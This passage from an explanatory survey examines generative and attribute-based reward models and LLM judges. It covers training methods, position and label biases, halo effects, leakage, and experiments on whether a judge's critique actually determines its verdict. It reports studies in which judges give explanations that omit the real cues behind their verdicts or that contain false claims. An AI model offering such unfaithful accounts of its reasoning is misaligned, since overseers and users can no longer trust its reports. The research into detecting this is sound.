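- for the three that chose B, (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82
- for the two that chose A, (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22

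Training then makes the texts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. All the tokens in a text share one advantage, so if a critique that chose B gives the correct word count but falsely states that B has the right delivery date, training reinforces both statements. If a critique that chose A points out the wrong date, training discourages that true and useful observation. Over many thousands of cases, statements that tend to lead to correct verdicts should become more common, but the procedure doesn't check individual statements.

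When all five verdicts on a pair agree, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. For RightDiff, Chen and colleagues therefore sampled eight judgments of each remaining pair after imitation and kept only pairs that the model had judged correctly two to six times. They drew 5,000 of these for reinforcement learning, so the model trained mostly on pairs where its own critiques disagreed.

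### J1

J1, a family of judges from Meta, relies on this second kind of training alone. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They asked the models to think before judging and trained them with GRPO on 22,000 pairs of answers, without collecting any human preferences. For 17,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong final result.

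Because the researchers built each pair this way, they knew which answer was better. If the altered version of the shop employee's request had no word limit, the worse answer might be a fine email of 160 words that broke the original limit. A critique that chose the other email because of the limit would earn a reward of 1, and so would one that chose it for its tone.

Models that compare two answers are known to have position bias, which means their verdict can change when the answers swap places. To reduce this, J1 was trained with both orders of each pair in the same batch. One version also gave the reward only if the model chose correctly in both orders. On a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, the original 8B Llama model changed its verdict in 44% of cases when the order changed. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and adding the stricter reward reduced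 it to 29%. The 70B model trained on both orders still changed its verdict in 22% of cases. In each of these cases, the model's critique supports a different answer depending on the order, and a user who sees only one critique cannot tell that the reverse order would have changed the verdict.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried several ways of ending the text. The model can name the better answer, score both answers, or do both, in which case the scores are part of its reasoning and only the named answer counts. Another version reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It is trained on the same pairs and rewarded when the better answer gets the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect this version, but their scores can tie, as they did in 9% of cases with the 8B model.

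Although training did not reward any intermediate steps, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own answer to compare with the others, and recheck whether each answer is correct. These steps make the text easier to follow, and they presumably persisted because they led to correct verdicts more often. Most versions that compare pairs settled at around 500 tokens of reasoning.

RM-R1 differs from J1 mainly in starting with imitation. Its reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When Chen and colleagues skipped imitation, the model gradually learned to write longer reasoning, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. DeepSeek-GRM's rule gives 1 if the best answer receives the highest score and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie. *Think-RM* (2025) describes a version with graded verdicts from −3 to 3, where the model gets the full reward for the exact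 grade and part of it for preferring the right answer by the wrong margin. All of these rewards depend only on the verdict or scores at the end of the text.

As of October 2026, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes correctness of the final preference as the typical training signal. Newer methods also reward the critique, but only when the verdict is right. EnGRICH learns this critique reward partly from human critiques and adds it to the reward of 1 for a correct verdict, so a correct verdict with a worthless critique still earns 1. RightDiff multiplies the two rewards, so the same combination earns nothing. RightDiff judges critiques against the list of differences that the example-writing model found earlier, so a critique gets no credit for a valid difference missing from that list.

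### One reward from many critiques

A generative reward model usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The same model can therefore write different critiques of the same two answers and reach different verdicts. Its overall probability of a verdict is a sum over all the critiques that it might write:

P(verdict | case) = Σ_c P(c | case) × P(verdict | case, c)

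The case is the prompt and the two answers. P(c | case) is the probability that the model writes critique c, and P(verdict | case, c) is the probability that it then gives a given verdict. If P(verdict | case, c) were the same for every critique, the critique would not affect the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing the critique.

Nobody can list every possible critique, so developers sample a few and average. Suppose that a reward model writes five critiques of the emails:

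| Main point of the critique | Verdict | Probability of B after this critique |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps to the 100-word limit and A does not | B | 0.98 |
| A's warmth does not make up for its length | B | 0.95 |
| B is more specific because it includes the address | B | 0.90 |
| B gives the wrong delivery date | A | 0.12 |
| B reveals the customer's home address | A | 0.05 |

The average is 0.60. Counting votes gives the same result here, since three of the five critiques favor B. If developers use this figure as the reward for B, none of the five critiques explains it, because each gives a nearly certain verdict, while the reward reflects the model's conflicting verdicts. The third and fifth critiques even disagree on whether the same address is a merit or a fault.

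Showing the user one of the three critiques from the majority would require choosing among them and would hide both objections to B. A summary of all five critiques would be more informative, but the model would have to write it after the vote, so the reward could not have depended on it.

The reward splits exactly into one part per critique: 0.196, 0.190, 0.180, 0.024 and 0.010. This resembles the split into attribute contributions, but each part belongs to a whole critique, and two of the critiques mention the length limit. Counting how often each reason appears would give a rough picture of what influences the model. It would not show why the model mentions length more often than privacy, because that depends on P(c | case), and no critique explains how likely the model was to write it.

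Five critiques are also a small sample. If the true probability of choosing B is 0.6, a majority of five will choose A about 32% of the time. A user could ask for the same judgment twice and receive opposite verdicts, each with a confident critique. Developers can avoid this by having the model always write the most probable next token, which normally produces the same text every time. But the user then sees only one critique, with no sign that others were nearly as likely to support the opposite verdict.

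In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the printed critique does not match the reward, which is averaged over all the sampled critiques. A solution to an algebra problem simplifies an expression wrongly. The printed critique finds the mistake, gives the right result and answers "No", which on its own would suggest a reward close to zero. The reward is 0.438, so other critiques must have put a high probability on "Yes".

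Averaging over several critiques is common because it helps somewhat. J1's 70B model improved from 69.6% to 70.4% on one collection of benchmarks when it used 32 critiques per pair instead of one. At 500 tokens each, 32 critiques take about 16,000 tokens per verdict. Critique-out-Loud averages the scores that follow its sampled critiques. DeepSeek-GRM adds its scores instead, so eight critiques give a total between 8 and 80, which allows finer distinctions than one score out of 10.

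DeepSeek-GRM's developers worried that some of the critiques in a vote would be biased or poor, so they trained an additional reward model to estimate whether each critique is correct and used it to guide the vote. Salim similarly objects that voting is a coarse way to assess reasoning, and trains a small scorer to grade each line of reasoning. These scalar models may well improve the verdict, but the verdict then depends partly on unexplained scores that favour some critiques over others.

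### What free text can express

A critique can raise an issue that no attribute covers, such as the home address in email B, and can show exactly where an answer goes wrong. RM-R1 is instructed to mark quotations from each answer separately from paraphrases. In the cable problem, the critique identified the step that charged $8 for two services, which a correctness score could not have done.

The importance of a reason can change with the case. Mahan and colleagues compare two judges on a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge writes that the longer list is more comprehensive. The trained judge writes that the short answer lacks detail but prefers it because the user asked for two species. If the user had asked for an overview of ocean life, a judge could reasonably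 reject the short answer for the same lack of detail. A gating network can also shift weight between attributes, but it doesn't give a reason for the shift.

RM-R1 even writes down weights for its criteria. When comparing two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it assigns 40% to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. The stated reason is that correct medical information is crucial. Its critique then lists two symptoms in the first list, certain skin lesions and vision loss, as not typical of the disease, and it picks the second list. Chen and colleagues present this as correctly identifying errors. The claim about vision loss is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, but the critique is specific enough for a reader to check it.

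An attribute model multiplies a score by a weight such as 0.4, but RM-R1's 40% is text, and no step in the calculation multiplies anything by it. If a developer changed it to 10%, the verdict would change only if the network responded to the new figure when choosing between A and B.

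## Whether attribute scores state the real reasons for a judgment

The argument that attribute vectors are faithful is simple. The table of weights and scores for the two emails is the calculation that made B win, so it cannot misreport that calculation as a critique might. The argument has three premises:

- The model computes its verdict from the scores alone. Otherwise the scores are only a commentary printed next to the verdict.
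- Each score measures the quality in its name. Otherwise the table shows real causes under the wrong labels.
- The scores are distinct enough to be separate reasons. Otherwise the table presents one reason as several.

Developers can guarantee the first premise by design, but they have to test the other two.

### Scores that produce a verdict and scores that accompany it

In a weighted sum, each score has exactly the effect shown in the table. If B's tone score rises by one point, B's total rises by 0.2, because no later step can undo the change. In ArmoRM, a gating network sets the weights for each prompt, so the scores explain a verdict only together with those weights.

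A language model acting as a judge can list attribute scores without adding them up to reach its verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studies such judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It first rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justifying each rating. It then considers how much each criterion should matter for the task and gives an overall verdict. The five ratings and the verdict all use the same five-step scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

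To find out how closely the verdict followed the list, the researchers fitted a regression:

o = β_0 + β_1 f_1 + β_2 f_2 + … + β_5 f_5 + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, f_1 to f_5 are the ratings on the five criteria, and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. For a true weighted sum with fixed weights, ε would always be zero. For these judges it was large:

| Judge | Variation in the verdict that the criteria leave unexplained |
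|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures come from a version of the formula that also includes squares and products of the ratings. It explained only two to four percentage points more than the plain sum. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer judges may follow their own lists more closely.

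The figures probably overstate the problem. The judge is instructed to weigh the criteria afresh for each task, but the regression uses the same weights for every task. If a judge gave correctness double weight on medical questions and style double weight on poems, each verdict could follow exactly from its ratings, and the regression would still fail to explain some of the variation in verdicts. Formatting errors also add some noise. When a program could not find a rating in the judge's text, the researchers recorded "no preference", which happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings in the two runs without reasoning. Such errors can't be the main cause for QwQ-32B, though, because the regression left about 60% unexplained both in a run with 5.2% of ratings missing and in one with 0.8%.

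Averaging can hide the gap completely. Arena-Hard Auto combines individual verdicts into a ranking of models, and the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in those rankings. A developer who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the judge applies its criteria almost perfectly, but this wouldn't help a user find out why one answer lost.

For a judge like this, the list of ratings is more like a numerical critique, since it comes before the verdict and may or may not influence it. A developer can easily fix this by discarding the judge's overall verdict and computing one from the ratings with published weights, as Go and colleagues and Sprejer and colleagues do with the scores from their language models. The calculation is then faithful by design, although the new verdicts may be less accurate if the judge's own verdicts drew on useful information that the ratings left out.

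Even an exact sum covers only the last step of the computation, and a large term in it does not always have a large effect on the score. A scalar reward model's score is an exact sum of amounts that the network's layers add one after another. Nadaf measured how much each part of a network added, then replaced that part's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one to measure the effect on the score. In one pair of answers judged by an earlier version of Skywork, part of the last layer added 5.60 points, more than any other part, but replacing its activity barely changed the score. Replacing the activity of the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Over three pairs per model, the rank correlation between amount added and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

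Three pairs are a very small sample, but the mismatch has a general cause. A change in an early layer alters everything computed after it, while late layers can often compensate for one another. This problem doesn't arise when attribute scores are summed, because no layers follow them, but it can still arise inside the network that produces the scores.

### Learned components and the verdicts they decide

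The difference between contributing to a verdict and deciding it also matters for models whose components get their names after training. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) study a reward model with 20 learned components, each a linear layer that scores any answer. A small network called the router reads the prompt and sets a weight for each component, much like ArmoRM's gating network, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Training uses only preference labels. Afterwards, for each component, a language model reads ten examples in which that component was prominent and describes what they have in common.

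The description depends on which ten examples the language model is given. An earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers chose the prompts on which the component had its highest routing weight. But the router doesn't receive the answers, so its weights show only which prompts go to a component, not how the component scores answers. Suppose two components both get a high weight on requests for business emails, but one gives higher scores to warm answers and the other to brief ones. Their top prompts could be the same, and both might get the description "requests for business emails", even though they rank the same two answers in opposite order.

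The new method, Contribution Contrast or CoCo, chooses the pairs of answers with the largest value of

c_k = w_k(x) × |r_k(A) − r_k(B)|

where w_k(x) is the router's weight for component k on prompt x, and r_k is the component's score for an answer. This is the size of the component's contribution to the verdict. A component with a weight of 0.6 and a score difference of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a difference of 1.5 contributes 0.3, so the second makes the better example despite its lower weight. On data from Reddit, the resulting descriptions usually cover both the kind of prompt and the preference. One reads "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", and another "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies".

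Wang, Mu and colleagues then checked whether a component's top examples represent its role in the full model. On Reddit data, the component and the full model preferred the same answer in 92.9% of these examples. For the earlier router-based model, the figure was 61.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The new model's label accuracy was slightly lower, at 68.6% compared with 70.4%.

This gain came more from the new training than from better examples. Agreement was 77.9% when the researchers kept the new model but chose examples by routing weight, and 64.5% when they chose examples by contribution in a model trained the old way. The new training encourages each verdict to rest on a few large contributions, spreads the contributions over all the components, and keeps the components from becoming alike.

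A component can have high agreement without deciding the verdict. When the researchers removed a component, only 7.2% of verdicts changed on the examples where it contributes most. The email table shows why this figure can be so low. Removing an attribute reverses the verdict only if the attribute favoured the winner by more than the winner's lead. B leads by 0.2, so it loses without instruction following, which contributes 0.9, but still wins without conciseness, which contributes 0.1. Removing correctness or tone increases B's lead.

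A component can therefore be a real part of the calculation without being decisive, so a removal rate of 7.2% doesn't make the explanation false. But a reader who learns that an answer won for its "practical advice" will probably assume that it would have lost without that component, which is wrong for about 93% of even the strongest examples. An explanation should give the winner's lead along with the contributions, so that readers can see whether any contribution exceeds the lead.

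Agreement can also be high because the components have all learned nearly the same preference. This happened to all 20 components in a version trained without the extra pressures. They agreed with the full model on 99.8% of their top examples, but removing one changed only 0.02% of the verdicts. By the removal measure, choosing examples by contribution did no better than choosing them by routing weight in the same model (7.9% against 8.3%).

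The descriptions are also only a rough guide to the components. A language model rated how well the descriptions fitted Reddit examples that had not been used to produce them, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with how much the components contributed. On another data set, three of the 20 components had the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

### Leakage

A score with a name chosen in advance can also respond to things the name doesn't cover. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this leakage. A concept bottleneck model might identify a bird by first scoring named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicting the species. Like a weighted sum, the prediction depends only on those scores. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information beyond the named concepts and the second step uses it.

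Training the scores and the verdict together rewards scores that improve the verdict, even if they partly reflect something other than the named attribute. Suppose labellers prefer short answers and the attribute list has no entry for length. Training can then improve the verdicts by raising the tone score of short answers from 3.0 to 3.3. Rounded to whole numbers, the score still matches people's ratings of tone, but with a weight of 0.2, the increase adds 0.06 to a short answer's total. The table would list this increase under tone, and a developer who lowered the weight of tone would unknowingly weaken the preference for short answers too.

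ArmoRM's developers avoided this incentive by training its scores only on ratings, not on preferences. The scorer in a compositional preference model answers separate questions with whole numbers, which leaves less room for extra information. Neither design helps if the ratings mix several qualities. Most of ArmoRM's scores still rose with wordiness until its developers corrected them.

The mixing can start in the written definitions. The instructions that Feuer and colleagues gave their judges define correctness to include following every instruction about style and formatting, and they add that short answers typically score higher on correctness. Under this definition, email A would lose points for correctness because it has 160 words, and a reader who saw the low score would look for a factual error even though everything in the email is true.

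A score can also reflect features of the text that its designers did not intend it to measure. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They measured agreement with the median rating of three experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma's fluency rating matched theirs on only 13%. The fluency rubric penalizes capitalization and formatting errors, and every summary in the collection is in lower case, which Haldar and colleagues suggest may have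 contributed to the disagreement. If so, the fluency scores partly measured capitalization.

Such a flaw does not affect the verdict if both answers are in lower case, because both lose the same points. The models' unrounded fluency scores still ranked the summaries in modest agreement with the experts (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30). The flaw would matter if only one of the two answers lacked capitals, because the table would then show unusual typography as clumsy writing.

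The models' internal states contained better information about fluency than their scores did. Simple classifiers trained on expert ratings, using a few dozen features of those states, reached 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Training a classifier on the models' own score outputs also helped, but less. The reported score therefore omits some of what the model represented about the summary. The experiment does not show that the model used those features to produce the score.

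The standard behind a score can also depend on which model gives it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 students' practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models' scores correlated almost equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models' averages differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. One update, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points. A constant difference in harshness does not affect a choice between two answers scored by the same model, but it weakens the claim that a tone score of 3 has a fixed meaning, since the same email might get a 4 after an update.

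Developers often defend a named score by showing that it correlates with people's ratings of the same quality. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, explain why this is weak evidence. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, that trained raters had scored on ten aspects and overall. Language models' overall scores for these essays correlated strongly with the human ratings of complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. An overall score measures none of these in particular, but good writers tend to do well on all of them. Bannò and colleagues therefore ask whether a scorer can tell which aspects of an essay are strong or weak compared with the same writer's average. On this test, the language models tended to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, while the human was better at finding strengths.

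The most direct way to check a reward model's attribute scores is to edit one quality of an answer and see which scores change. Correcting the delivery date in email B should raise its correctness score without changing its tone score. Making the greeting warmer should raise only the tone score. He and colleagues used such edits to test reasons for a total score, and the same method would work for each attribute.

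A puzzling result from Nadaf shows why such checks are worth making even for components that clearly affect the score. Nadaf used example texts to derive a direction in Skywork's internal states for each of several concepts, then pushed the states along it. Pushing towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and pushing towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. The more likely explanation seems to be that both directions contain something else that the example texts shared, and that neither name describes what the reward model was responding to. It is also possible that a reward model would reward confidence in some places and caution in others.

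### Halo effects

When people rate something on several attributes, their overall impression can influence scores that should be separate. Researchers call this the halo effect. If a general good impression raised four of an answer's scores in the same way, those scores reflect one reason to prefer the answer, not four.

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of their five criteria and concluded that the criteria behave almost interchangeably. The correlations alone can't prove this. One group of models they compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to an early version of GPT-4, which is better at nearly everything, so a perfect judge would also have produced high correlations. The instructions may have raised the correlations further by linking short answers to both correctness and conciseness.

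Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows a closely related problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu calculated a standard measure of how consistently the points on a list are met or missed together. This measure was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for an error-free answer key. In simulations with the model's error rate held constant, changing only the mix of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68. A number that seems to describe the judge can therefore depend mostly on the answers being judged. Correlations between criteria need the same caution, and the best safeguard is to also calculate them from trusted scores for the same answers.

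Sunkavalli separated halo from real quality with a statistical model that predicts each part of an essay's grade from the essay's quality, that part's difficulty, and the grader's harshness. The model's errors should be unrelated if the grader judges each part separately, so correlations between them measure halo. If essays that score higher than expected for grammar also tend to score higher than expected for argument, the grader is probably carrying an impression over from one to the other.

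Sunkavalli had registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting any data. On the Brazilian essays, the average halo of the 12 models was 0.26. The planned comparison was with trained human graders of English essays, whose average was 0.15, and it narrowly suggested that the models were worse. But the two groups had graded different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models grade two sets of the English essays by the same criteria as the humans, and the result reversed:

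| English essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No language model exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, for good reasons. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison, which was not in the registered plan, only after seeing the result of the first. The measure is also unstable. The same human graders had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the language models.

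Matching human graders is a modest standard for an explanation. A median of 0.37 still means that the scores have a good deal in common that essay quality doesn't explain. Reward models such as HelpSteer2's learn their attributes from human ratings, so they may well learn the raters' halo effect too.

Asking for each score separately seems to reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models grade each part of the Brazilian essays in a separate request, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Compositional preference models already score attributes separately, while ArmoRM computes all its scores from one internal state. The experiment compared ways of asking a language model for written scores, so it isn't direct evidence about ArmoRM, but a general impression in a shared internal state could easily affect all the scores.

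Haldar and colleagues also used a separate prompt for each criterion, and their models separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did. They measured how closely each rater's scores on two criteria agreed, again with Krippendorff's alpha, and averaged the results over all six pairs of criteria. The average was 0.45 for crowd workers, who gave much the same rating on all four criteria. It was 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen.

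Gemma and the experts did not separate the attributes in the same way. The experts' ratings for consistency and fluency tended to agree (0.43), while Gemma's tended to disagree (−0.42). Gemma's most similar ratings were for coherence and fluency (0.53), which the experts rated differently (−0.17). Part of the pattern may come from the measure, since alpha also falls when one set of ratings is higher overall than the other. Gemma gave high ratings for consistency and low ones for fluency, which would lower alpha even if it had ranked the summaries identically on both. The low fluency ratings may also have been about capital letters, and a score can differ from the others because it measures the wrong thing.

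Evidence from inside the models suggests that they partly separate the criteria. Haldar and colleagues selected the internal features that tracked expert ratings in each half of their data. Selections for the same criterion overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different criteria. Nadaf found something similar in ArmoRM, where the similarity between the directions for four qualities, including helpfulness, safety and correctness, ranged from 0.34 to 0.95. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, so the model represents the closest pair of qualities almost identically.

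The pattern of scores within a single verdict also offers some evidence about the reasons behind it. A general good impression would favour the same answer on every attribute, but in the email table A scores higher on correctness and tone and B on instruction following and conciseness, so at least two separate considerations must have affected the scores. There may be fewer than four, because B's advantages on instruction following and conciseness both come from its length. A reader would do better to add those two contributions, 0.9 and 0.1, and treat length as one reason worth a full point.

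## Whether the critique determines the verdict

An attribute total is calculated from its scores. The fact that a critique comes before its verdict doesn't establish that it led to the verdict, although readers naturally assume it did.

### Two routes from the case to the verdict

When a generative reward model chooses its verdict, its input contains the prompt, both answers and the critique it has just written. The case can therefore affect the verdict by two routes:

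- **Case → critique → verdict.** The model writes that email A has 160 words, and this sentence makes a verdict for B more likely.
- **Case → verdict.** Something in the case, such as the order of the emails or the home address in B, makes a verdict for B more likely whatever the critique contains.

If the model writes the critique first, the critique can influence the verdict, but the emails can still influence it directly because they remain in the input when the model chooses. If the verdict comes first, only the direct influence is possible. A language model that writes from left to right cannot use text it has not written yet, so a critique that follows the verdict can only justify it.

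Repeated sampling gives some evidence for the first route. In the example with five sampled critiques, the probability of B ranged from 0.05 to 0.98 for the same case, so only the wording of the critiques can explain the difference. But many critiques end with a sentence such as "Answer B is therefore the better answer", and a model could copy its verdict from that sentence and ignore the reasons above it. To learn more, researchers remove the critique, replace or edit it while keeping the case fixed, or change an irrelevant cue in the case and check whether the critique mentions the cue's effect.

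### Removing the critique

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran a removal test on 13 language models. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders. The judges normally explained their assessment before giving a verdict. In the removal test, the instructions allowed only the verdict. The researchers then counted how often a judge contradicted itself when the two answers swapped places. These are some of the results for a hard set, in which one model had written all six answers:

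| Judge | Inconsistent pairs with an explanation | Inconsistent pairs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Without an explanation, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on an easier set, which had answers from six models of very different ability, and seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while some top models stay as consistent or improve without it. But GPT-4o-mini improved on the hard set despite being the second least consistent judge there, and a Qwen3 model with only four billion parameters hardly changed.

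Writing an explanation clearly affected Qwen3-30B's verdicts. Results for the judges whose averages did not change are harder to interpret, because many of their individual verdicts could still have changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it replies, so telling it to give only the verdict may have removed the written explanation but not the reasoning. The test measures consistency rather than agreement with people, and a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent even if people often disagreed with it.

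Even a large effect from removing the critique does not show that its content mattered. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, and found that disturbing their written reasoning had an effect mostly through format. The presence of reasoning mattered more than its content. A removal test therefore needs a control that replaces the critique with filler text. The researchers also rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, but its dependence on content did not measurably improve. They suggest that a model can earn such a reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content.

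### Replacing or editing the critique

A replacement test leaves a critique in place but changes its content. For the emails, a researcher could change "at 160 words it breaks the user's limit" to "at 96 words it stays within the user's limit", delete the critique's concluding sentence, and let the model choose. If the probability of B falls sharply, the statement about length influenced the verdict. If it does not fall, the model may have ignored the critique, or it may have checked the false statement against the email and disregarded it.

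*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) applies the test to a pair of models. One answers a question and gives its reasons, and the other, a verifier, decides whether the answer is supported. Corrupting the reasons changed the verifier's decision in 34% to 55% of cases. Harmless edits changed it about as often as rerunning the same input, which did so in 1.5% of cases. The effect depended heavily on the verifier. Corrupted reasons changed 75% to 77% of decisions when Qwen was the verifier and 28% when Claude was. In 13 of the 42 corruptions the researchers audited, the answer was still correct and the verifier rejected it because of the corrupted reasons. These results are strong evidence that one model's text can change another model's verdict, though the verifier's task in this setup included reading the reasons.

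A model's own reasoning can steer it too. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the private reasoning of three open models as they made lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without the insertions, the models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The inserted text was an instruction to avoid Einstein, with either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (he was human, and the model hated humans). Across 50 such lists, the share of answers containing the expected name fell to between 7% and 14% for two Qwen models. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell to 26% with extreme reasons and 44% with mild ones. These models were making lists rather than judging anything, and the inserted text was an order ("I must avoid Einstein"). An observation about a delivery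 date would probably affect the output less.

Replacement tests on trained generative reward models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from designs in which one model writes the critique and another scores the answers. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, for example, bad critiques lowered the scorer's accuracy. A model that writes the critique and gives the verdict in one pass might rely less on the critique, since it can compute a preference while processing the answers and then generate a critique to match.

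Training a model only on correct outcomes does not ensure that its verdict depends on its critique. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much models' final answers depended on their written reasoning, and found that such training could raise accuracy without raising that dependence. Fine-tuning on a small set of expert reasoning raised dependence, as did adding a reward for it. The effect of the added reward seems to conflict with the result in *Why2Speak*, though the two papers use different tasks and measures. Any gain in dependence also needs to be tested with the filler control before it counts as reliance on the content of the reasoning.

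Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, do work with trained generative reward models, but they grade the critique as an argument. Their training method, DeCert, scores whether a critique's claims hold up, whether it covers the issues that matter, and how well it supports its verdict. Supporting a verdict is easy to confuse with causing it. Each criterion k has a weight ω_k and a comparison value d_k between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). If the critique leaves a criterion open, its value can lie anywhere in that range. Support is the lowest value that

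v × Σ ω_k d_k

can take, where v is 1 for a verdict for A and −1 for a verdict for B.

The weights in the second email table are 0.4 for correctness, 0.3 for instruction following, 0.2 for tone and 0.1 for conciseness. Suppose a critique with a verdict for B establishes that B is fully better on instruction following and conciseness and that A is fully better on tone, but does not mention correctness. If correctness favoured A completely, the sum would be 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2 in A's favour, so support for B is −0.2 and the critique does not justify its verdict. If the critique also established that the emails were equally correct, support for B would rise to 0.2 and the verdict would be justified.

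Checking whether a critique supports the verdict is useful, since a critique that doesn't is a poor justification. But a model that chose response B because of its position could still write a critique that strongly supports that choice, so the check can't show whether the critique determined the verdict.

### Cues that critiques leave out

The third kind of experiment changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the date labels in *The Silent Judge*. Verdicts in that study also favoured answers labelled as human work over those labelled as a language model's, and favoured both over answers of unknown origin. No justification mentioned these labels either. Marioriyad and colleagues found a similar order in their wider test, where verdicts favoured answers credited to an expert over those credited to an ordinary person, again with little or no acknowledgement of the labels.

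Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ask whether the explanation as well as the verdict stays the same when only a cue changes. Their judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. Each compared two summaries of a document, drawn from a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The labels presented one as a language model's work and the other as the product of older summarizing software. There were five conditions:

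- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the labels as assigned.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels first, then the original ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

The researchers compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it works with four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first writes notes on each criterion with quotations, then must base its scores and verdict on those notes without changing them. In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

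| Procedure | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations echoing the padding as a merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Four criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Naming criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding than giving them no structure did, presumably because padding looks like completeness. The printed prompts for the first two procedures put the verdict before the explanation, although the paper describes the criteria-based judge as reasoning first. If the judges followed that format, their explanations could not have influenced their verdicts, and the comparison is partly between writing the evidence before the verdict and writing it after.

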